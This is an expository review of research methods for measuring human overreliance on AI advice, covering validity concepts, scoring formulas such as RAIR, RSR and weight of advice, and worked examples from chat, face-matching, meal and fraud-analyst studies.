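# Designing user studies of AI overreliance: ecological validity, generalisability and the cognitive validation of behavioural measures

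## What studies of AI overreliance measure, and the kinds of validity they need

In most research, overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) investigate it mainly through user studies. They give people a task and an AI that makes some mistakes, then count how many of those mistakes people accept. This count matters to policymakers who want humans to oversee AI systems, because oversight fails if the overseer accepts the system's errors. How far the count generalises to ordinary use depends on the researchers' choice of task, errors, participants, payment, time limit and scoring rule.

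*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with most of the usual parts of an overreliance study. In it, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a large language model, and the researchers had instructed it which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's randomly assigned group. The student learned the correct answer after each conversation.

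In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the student's first answer, so the advisor was right about half the time. Students who had seen it be wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer in 61% of cases. Yet in a survey afterwards, the same group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

### Reliance, trust and overreliance

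The 61% measures reliance, the observable use of an AI's output in one's own decision or work. The 2.5 is the kind of questionnaire answer that researchers use to measure trust, which is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or may have little trust in it but use it because the workload is too heavy to manage without it. However, according to *Trust Us*, a paper on models of trust in AI, the two works that researchers cite most often for a definition of trust differ, with one defining it as an attitude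 and the other as an intention.

Trust scores follow reliance loosely at best, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the AI and their tendency to take its recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. But the correlation was negative within each of three groups that saw different explanations. It was −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in the third, where it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Such a reversal can arise when groups differ in both average trust and average agreement with the AI. In that case, the pooled correlation reflects differences between the groups and misrepresents how trust relates to reliance among the individuals within them.

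Other studies also found that trust does not always match reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants' dependence on the automation rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings stayed flat. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI despite their low trust in it, which they attributed to its invented facts and weak mathematics. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. Trust still matters, and Lee and See concluded from their review that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they distrust. But to find out whether people accept errors, researchers have to show them errors.

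Definitions of overreliance vary in strictness. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) defines it simply as accepting incorrect output. The 61% is not an overreliance rate by that definition, because the advisor was right in about half of those conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also includes delegating to a system when one should not. Stricter definitions also require that the person would, or should, have done better without the AI. Researchers disagree about whether to count someone who copies a wrong answer but would have got the question wrong anyway, since that person loses little by copying. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice, ten took the person's own first answer into account,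 and two used a scheme based on the AI's influence on the person.

Appropriate reliance means telling correct from incorrect AI advice and acting on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will make few mistakes but still not meet this definition. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu raise a serious objection to grading people this way, drawn from work by Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in a hundred thousand where it is wrong, grading by outcome counts this as inappropriate reliance, even though following the AI was a sensible strategy. Most studies grade by outcome, which is a good way to learn whether errors get through but not whether people behaved unreasonably.

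### From autopilots to chatbots

The vocabulary of overreliance comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which they equated with overreliance, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms and warned that misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Human-factors researchers speak of complacency when operators stop watching a system that usually works, and of automation bias when people accept a machine's recommendation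 instead of examining the evidence themselves.

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the number of studies surged around 2020, and the machine was now typically a classifier, a model that labels cases, for example by predicting that a defendant will reoffend or marking a review as fake. Researchers borrowed their procedure from older work on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers from this period. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to counting jellybeans in a photograph and picking medicines for imaginary aliens. Artificial tasks are useful because lay people can do them and the researcher controls what they know, but Lai and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in real applications.

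Recent experiments still use much of that design. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most published between 2023 and 2025, 20 recruited novices and 20 used a two-step protocol, in which participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. Seven used a simulated AI, meaning prepared output that the researchers presented as an AI's. Jones and colleagues kept the two-step protocol but added a conversation between the steps.

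Measuring reliance by whether a user accepts or rejects an answer is harder in conversation, for reasons that Ibrahim and colleagues set out. A user talking with a chatbot may never reach a single point at which they accept or reject an answer. An answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and a user can reject its conclusion but keep its framing of the problem. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, whether to delegate at all becomes a more important question than whether to accept an answer. One response is to study records of real conversations, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) does. These records preserve the user's own purposes and surroundings, but they contain only what the user typed next and leave out most of what the user believed or went on to do.

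### Four kinds of validity

Validity is a property of the conclusions researchers draw from a study, so one experiment can support some conclusions well and others badly. The chat experiment illustrates the four kinds of validity that matter in studies of overreliance.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they observed. Because Jones and colleagues assigned students to groups at random, they can attribute the gap between the always-right advisor (95% of students adopted its answer in the last conversation) and the always-wrong one (61%) to the advisor's track record. They cannot do the same for the change within the always-wrong group, where the advisor persuaded only 35% of the students it disagreed with in the fourth conversation but 61% in the fifth. Students did not necessarily regain trust in the advisor,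 because the researchers had chosen questions students felt sure about for the first four conversations and one they felt unsure about for the last.

Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of some unobserved quality, the construct. Interpreting the 61% as a measure of low scrutiny requires accounting for how unsure the students already were. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

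External validity, or generalisability, is how far a result holds for other people, test items, tasks, settings and AI models. The students were about 22 years old on average and talked to one model, which OpenAI has since deprecated. The researchers also chose their questions partly because they were hard. A separate group of undergraduates got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

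Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is how closely a study's conditions and the behaviour in it match those of real use. Outside a laboratory, few people learn within minutes whether a chatbot's advice was correct. Jones and colleagues noted this and removed the feedback in a second experiment. The advisor with a good record then persuaded people no more often than the one with a bad record. The unrealistic feedback had produced the earlier finding that people adjust to an AI's accuracy.

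Realism and generalisability are different properties of a study. An artificial experiment may reveal an effect that holds almost everywhere, while a perfect replica of one hospital ward may yield results that hold only on that ward. *Ecological Validity, External Validity, and Mundane Realism in Hearing Science* complains that researchers in that field and neighbouring ones now tacitly treat the two as the same.

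### Brunswik's cues and representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century, used the term more narrowly. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, illustrate his idea with an observer guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot see age directly, so they use hair colour, skin, posture and clothing, each of which correlates with age to some degree. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with what the observer wants to know, in this case the stranger's true age. Brunswik called the correlation between the cue and the observer's guess "cue utilization". The two correlations can differ, as when people rely heavily on a cue that predicts little.

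Users usually cannot see whether an AI's answer is correct, and Passi and colleagues report that people often judge it by its fluency, its length and how quickly it arrived. The ecological validity of fluency, in Brunswik's sense, is how well it predicts correctness for a given system and type of question. Some overreliance therefore comes from relying on cues with low ecological validity.

Brunswik worried that experimenters distort these correlations without noticing. In the rat experiments of his day, the food was always on the right, or always behind the black door, so a cue that would be merely helpful in nature became infallible. An overreliance study can distort cues too. If researchers write the wrong answers in the same assured prose as the right ones, participants can't use style to tell them apart. A hedge becomes a perfect sign of error if it is attached to every wrong answer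 and no right ones. The cue is then either less or more reliable than it is in real use, so participants' skill at reading it in the study may not transfer.

Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers first define a population of situations, then sample from it as carefully as they sample people. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) describes the "double standard" that Brunswik saw in psychology. Researchers would recruit hundreds of participants to judge other people's characters, show them only one or two people, and report a finding about how well humans judge one another. The participants and the people they judged were both samples, but only the sample of participants was large enough to generalise from. By the same reasoning, the 30 questions in the chat experiment are a sample, just as the 123 students are.

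Psychologists raised two objections. The first was that nobody can sample situations. Hammond answered that recording makes this increasingly easy, because researchers can, for example, replay real radar images to weather forecasters. There are now also examples closer to AI. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies the method to symptom-advice apps, drawing test cases from the situations to which the researchers want to generalise. Invented cases that vary age and symptoms independently would remove the natural link between age and disease. The second objection was that experimenters do not want to generalise beyond the laboratory and only want to test a hypothesis under conditions they choose. Hammond thought this an impasse. He asked only that researchers who take that position stop claiming that their experiments reflect "real life".

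### Surface realism and functional realism

Hammond also regretted that "ecological validity" had come to mean resemblance to the real world. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) go further in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. They argue that calling an experiment realistic is uninformative unless one names the setting it should match. Their example is a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats could not act naturally in small enclosures. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming anything concretely unfit about them. Calling a study of AI coding help "realistic" is similarly vague. The intended setting might be an engineer changing a bank's payment system or a student finishing homework, and a design that closely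 matches one may be a poor match for the other.

After naming the setting, researchers still have to decide which of its features the study should reproduce. Surface realism means that the screen, wording and materials resemble those of the real task. Functional realism means that the same causes drive behaviour, such as what people know, the consequences of an error for them, how much work it takes to check, and how often they expect the AI to be wrong. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist cited by Holleman and colleagues, came close to the functional idea when he asked whether the environment participants experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. For example, a strange laboratory room is much better suited to studying how children react to strange places than how they behave at home.

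A study can have surface realism without reproducing the causes of everyday reliance, or the reverse. Jones and colleagues made their chat window look like an ordinary messaging app. But the researchers chose the questions, told the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. Few everyday chatbot errors arise that way. The alien-medicine task resembles nothing people actually do, yet it may reproduce quite faithfully one real cause of reliance, which is having no knowledge of one's own to weigh against the advice.

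Surface realism is easier to establish than functional realism, since a reader can judge it from screenshots. Establishing functional realism requires a theory of why people rely on AI in that setting, which may be wrong. Clinical psychologists have met the same difficulty with tests of memory and attention. They call a test's resemblance to the mental demands of daily life "verisimilitude", and *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* notes that they assess it by judgement, without any empirical indicator.

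## How accepted errors are scored as overreliance

The same accepted errors can produce very different rates of overreliance, depending on which cases researchers count. Suppose a person answers 20 yes-or-no questions alone, then sees an AI's recommendation for each, and all 20 recommendations are wrong. On 8 questions, the person's first answer was already wrong, and they keep it. On the other 12, their first answer was right, but they switch to the AI's wrong answer on 3. The simplest measure, agreement with wrong advice, counts every final answer that matches an AI error, which gives 11 out of 20, or 55%. Counting only switches from right to wrong, as a share of the questions the person first got right, gives 3 out of 12, or 25%.

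Both figures are correct. A hospital needs the 55% to estimate how many of an AI's misdiagnoses its doctors would let through, and the 25% to estimate how often wrong advice would make them abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Eight patterns and the scores built on them

When every answer is either right or wrong, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. Raees and Papangelis tabulate how three measurement approaches label each combination. The version below adds counts for the imaginary person, assuming the same AI also gave 80 right recommendations. The person was wrong at first on 28 of those questions and switched to the AI's answer on 14 of them.

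| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Ignoring the first answer | Using the first answer | By the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Excluded | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
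| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 52 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial reliance |

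The labels that use the first answer come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They leave out the four rows in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer is different, the person has followed neither. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between cases where the AI convinces someone of an error and cases where the person could not have solved the problem anyway.

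An AI that confirms a person's mistake may stop them from looking at the question again, and a score that excludes the 8 shared mistakes will not count that harm.

The labels based on the AI's influence, which Cabitza and colleagues devised, use "over-reliance" even when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one. The same word therefore names a success in one column and a failure in another, so it is risky to compare two published rates without checking their formulas. The main formulas, applied to the imaginary person, are these:

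| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | Final answers matching wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers matching the AI ÷ all answers | 77/100 = 77% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 17/40 = 42.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from wrong to right ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 14/28 = 50% |
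| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 9/12 = 75% |

The 25% is 100% minus RSR. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis give another formula for overreliance, which divides the right-to-wrong switches by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. This would give 3 out of 40, or 7.5%, which does not match the labels in their table.

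Of the 22 experiments reviewed, 13 report an overreliance rate, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR. Eight report the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Neither fraction depends on whether the AI was right, so a high switch fraction is desirable only if the advice was mostly correct.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

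weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Weight of advice is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) Someone who guesses that a house is worth $400,000, hears $600,000 from the AI and settles on $500,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives 0 and adopting its figure gives 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also measures only how much the AI influenced the person, so researchers studying overreliance have to compare the weights people give to good and bad advice.

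Reporting RAIR and RSR separately is more informative than combining them, because a change to the AI can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations only described features of the case. But their RSR was somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than for people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

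A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input, found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that explanations help people catch errors, although the combined score alone might suggest that they do.

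### Answering before seeing the advice

The switch fraction, RAIR, RSR and weight of advice all require the person's first answer, which is why nearly all of the 22 experiments used the two-step protocol. Without the first step, researchers cannot separate the 8 shared mistakes from the 3 that the AI caused.

But asking people to answer first may change how they treat the advice, because they have already thought about the question and have an answer of their own to defend. Outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

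Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested how the timing of advice affects reliance. Online participants in Germany decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a working face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice next to the faces in half of the trials and had to press a key to see it in the other half, which they did only about 27% of the time. They were more likely to follow advice they had asked for than advice that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they did better on the pairs the AI got wrong but went without its help on the others. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

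The second experiment always showed the AI's verdict and let 77 people also request a similarity rating. People followed the AI less often when they requested the rating. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a rating when they already doubt the verdict. In either case, a comparison between people who requested information and people who did not partly reflects their state of mind beforehand.

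In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs of faces without advice, some with the AI's advice beside the faces, and some under a selective scheme, where they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. Accuracy was higher with either form of advice than without any, and almost the same for the two forms.

Whether selective advice reduced overreliance depends on the scoring rule. Participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it was shown next to the faces and in 0.9% under the selective scheme. Because the AI was wrong on only 7.5% of the pairs, these figures amount to about 28% and 12% of its errors. But on another 26% of its errors, participants under the selective scheme had already made the same mistake alone and, seeing no advice, had no chance to reconsider. Including those cases brings the total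 for selective advice to about 38%. The scheme therefore more than halved overreliance if only accepted advice is counted, but raised it by about a third if these shared mistakes are included.

The 26% also roughly estimates how often people make these mistakes without help. It is close to the 28% for simultaneous advice, which suggests that most errors in that condition would have happened without the AI. The estimate is uncertain because each participant encountered only three AI errors per condition, and Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few such cases to detect some effects.

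The experiment cannot isolate the effect of answering first, because the selective scheme also hid the advice whenever it agreed with the participant. A 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by asking two groups to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's assessment from the start, while the other answered alone and then again after seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the optimal rate but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow it.

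People may therefore rely on advice more judiciously under the two-step protocol than when the advice is there from the start. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by having a separate group answer the same questions without the AI. That group's error rate shows roughly how many of the accepted errors would have happened anyway, although not which individuals changed their minds.

### When an accepted error is a bad decision

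None of these scores shows that the person decided badly, since following a highly accurate AI can be sensible even in cases where it is wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers may attribute a loss in performance to bias only if a perfectly rational agent could have worked out the best response from what the participants were given. Participants must therefore know the available choices, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about the AI and the task to estimate the chance of each outcome.

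They illustrate the rule with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be late, know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and lose 50 cents for each bad booking decision. Those who also see explanations follow the AI's errors more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But the researchers never say how often flights in the study run late, and they describe the AI's confidence score too vaguely for anyone to convert it into a chance of delay. Even an ideal reasoner could not identify the best choice, so the study has no standard for judging the participants' choices as biased.

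Hullman and colleagues applied the rule to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information, and three of those ten did so in only some of their experimental conditions. Another four described their procedures in too little detail to judge. Only seven of the 39 analysed answers by the same rule they used to set payment, and 14 paid participants a flat amount.

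More recent work can have the same problem. Kokje and colleagues warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them how often. Their results show that participants accepted some errors but not, by this rule, that accepting them was unreasonable.

Hullman and colleagues argue that real users have goals and beliefs of their own, even if nobody has written them down. This answers the objection that withholding an AI's error rate and the payoffs makes a study more realistic because real users do not know them either. A traveller choosing a flight knows how much it matters to arrive on time, but a participant in a booking study has no trip to make and has to guess a goal if the researchers do not supply one. Different participants will guess differently, and the resulting variation comes from the vague instructions, not from differences in real travellers' aims.

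The reply is still partly right. Telling participants a system's exact error rate would spoil a study meant to estimate how many errors users accept when they know little about the system. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI changed people's accuracy even if the experiment does not meet their standard. But if real users lack the information to choose well, they too may be acting reasonably when they accept an error. Greater realism therefore supports a claim about how often users accept errors, but not a claim that they are biased.

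Withholding the error rate also does not guarantee realism. Someone who has used a tool at work for months will have learned something about where it fails, unlike a participant who started using it ten minutes ago.

The error rate matters less in some tasks. If a person can check an AI's sum in a few seconds, they can find out whether it is right without knowing how often the system makes mistakes. They still need to know whether the check is worth the effort, which depends on what a correct answer earns them.

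### Relying too much and relying at the wrong moments

Guo and colleagues judge reliance against a rational standard when researchers have each person's first answer. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the running example, this is the switch fraction, 42.5%. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how these relate to the truth. A person overrelies if their level is higher than the appropriate level and underrelies if it is lower.

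Suppose, generously, that the questions contain enough clues for a rational decision-maker to always tell whether the person or the AI is right. That decision-maker would follow the AI in the 28 of 40 disagreements (70%) where it is right. The imaginary person followed it in only 17, so by this definition they underrely on the AI, even though they ended up agreeing with 55% of its errors.

Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, given here as right answers out of 100:

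- B, what the person actually achieved, is 75.
- R₀, the better of always following the AI and never following it, is 80.
- R, the best result a rational decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the two answers, is 92, because the 8 shared mistakes remain.
- Rᵐ, the best result for someone who follows the AI exactly 17 times but always at the right moments, is 81.

The most that choosing well can add is R − R₀, or 12 answers, and this serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

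reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 11/12

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 6/12

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The imaginary person lost 11 answers by following the AI too rarely and 6 by following it on the wrong occasions. A designer who saw only the 55% might try to make the person more sceptical of all the AI's recommendations. That would probably lower the score further, since the AI is right in 70% of their disagreements.

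Separating how often people follow the AI from which answers they follow can change how real data are interpreted. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI help with questions from a law school admission test and suspected that explanations had made them overrely. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the rational level, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants needed help telling which answers to doubt, and a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

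The method can also identify tasks where people have little to add to the AI's answers. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from using their answers as well as the AI's.

The rational benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because no case repeats often enough to show how likely the AI is to be right on it. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which overstates the achievable score because it in effect lets the rational decision-maker know how each case in the data turned out. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it poorly suits tasks where they can combine the two.

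### Open-ended work

Long conversations with a chatbot often lack a first answer from the user, a single recommendation from the chatbot and an agreed right answer, so the table of eight patterns cannot be filled in. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this difficulty to three features of language models: people use them interactively, their output is complex text, and they serve many purposes.

Interactive use makes it hard to separate a person's own judgement from the advice. If someone drafts a plan with a chatbot over 20 messages, the chatbot's first suggestion may shape every question they ask afterwards. Comparing the final plan with the chatbot's last message would miss that influence. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the advice the user adopts at each turn, to see whether early suggestions anchor later decisions.

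With complex text, researchers also have to decide what counts as one act of reliance, such as accepting a word, a sentence, a factual claim or the direction of a whole argument. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, or comparing the meaning of texts sentence by sentence. Such measures show how much a person kept, but not whether they should have kept it. By edit distance, a writer who leaves 95% of a draft untouched but corrects its one false claim would appear more reliant than one who rewrites every sentence but preserves the false claim, even though the first writer relied on the AI well and the second did not.

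People also use models for purposes that may have no correct answer, such as advice about a career or a relationship. In these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. A person would have overrelied if they relied on the model and did not achieve the desired outcome, and underrelied if they did not rely on it and failed when relying on it would have brought success.

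Of these two definitions, only the one for underreliance depends on what would have happened otherwise. A person who takes a chatbot's advice on a job interview and is turned down would therefore count as overreliant even if nobody could have got them the job. The 8 shared mistakes raise the same problem, but it is harder to solve here because there is no first answer to show how the person would have done alone. A comparison group without the AI could show how people do on average, if its members are pursuing similar goals.

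When some of the facts can be checked, researchers can still plant errors in the model's output and count how many remain in the finished work. This gives a figure comparable to the 55%, the share of errors that get through, but not one comparable to the 25%.

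## Whether a laboratory task stands for real work

People who accept 55% of an AI's errors in a laboratory may accept more or fewer at work. The laboratory figure applies to work only if the task gives people similar reasons and means to doubt the AI. For example, an analyst at an online shop might review orders that a fraud-detection model flags as suspicious. Several features of this job affect how readily the analyst follows the model, and a laboratory version could change any of them.

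The analyst can check the model's score against the customer's past orders, delivery address and computer's location. Without those records, they would have little basis for disagreeing with it. Lai and colleagues point out that people may rely on an AI more from the start when a task is hard for them, so results from such a task may not apply where people outperform the AI.

The analyst can also pass an order to a senior colleague. A study that offers only "approve" and "decline" makes participants choose one even when they are unsure, so some of the acceptance it records is really indecision. A sensible analyst uses the base rate, here the share of suspicious orders that are in fact fraudulent, to judge how wary to be before looking at any details. Missing a fraudulent order for a laptop also loses the shop more money than missing one for a phone case, but a study that counts correct answers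 treats the two errors as equal.

### Predicting the AI's answer and making one's own decision

Many researchers who evaluate AI explanations use a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Participants typically read an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from such a task predict results from actual decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the plates. For half the session, its explanations showed four plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half they listed the ingredients it had recognised.

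In the proxy experiment, 183 online workers saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI.

Preferences reversed between the two experiments. On the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed example plates, but when people made actual decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. The proxy task also did not reveal a difference in how often people accepted the AI's errors. Participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with either kind of explanation (64%), and almost equally well when the explanation was faulty (40% and 41%). But people making their own decisions accepted 37% of the AI's errors with example plates and 52% with ingredient lists.

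Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. Participants cannot predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip the explanation and take the recommendation. In a follow-up study, 11 people made the actual decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example plates, as most people had on the proxy task. This fits the attention account, since talking through each decision may have made them attend more to the explanations. But most of the 11 were graduate students, so the change in preference could also reflect who took part.

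The two main experiments differed in other ways, including pay ($2 and $5) and whether participants knew the true fat content. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even the "actual" task differed somewhat from real life, since nobody had a meal to plan. People without the AI got only 46% of the questions right, no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against.

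### Fraud analysts at one merchant, studied twice

Two studies of professional fraud analysts show how much a laboratory task can differ from real work even when the users, data and AI model are all real. A large online merchant uses a model to score each order for fraud risk, automatically approves the safest and rejects the riskiest, and sends most of the rest to analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts review past orders in three stages. The analysts first saw only the order data (200 orders), then the data and the model's score (another 200), and finally the data, the score and an explanation (300 for each of three explanation methods). Each explanation listed the six details that had most raised or lowered the score. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or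 decline them.

In the study by Jesus and colleagues, analysts were most accurate (62.0%) when they saw neither score nor explanation. The study reported that adding any of the three kinds of explanation to the score raised accuracy from 51.0% to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied the same merchant and three analysts again in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Four of the researchers had worked on the first study. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders sent for review. Analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They reviewed 500 orders in each condition. In two new placebo conditions, the explanations listed either random details or irrelevant ones, such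 as the last two digits of an internet address.

The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main score with Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

Percent Dollar Regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

They estimated the costs from the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts. A legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because the customer will probably spend another $300 later. Declining it costs $80 on average, given a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The printed formula adds this $300 as a negative number, which would make missed fraud look profitable, so its sign has to be reversed. Escalated orders count as correct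 but add ten minutes to the decision time.

The table gives the accuracy figures from both studies and the other results from the second study. The three explanation methods are LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Dollar regret, 2022 | Time per order, 2022 | Escalated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s | 5.9% |
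| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s | 2.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s | 2.6% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s | 2.8% |
| Data, score and random details | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s | 1.6% |

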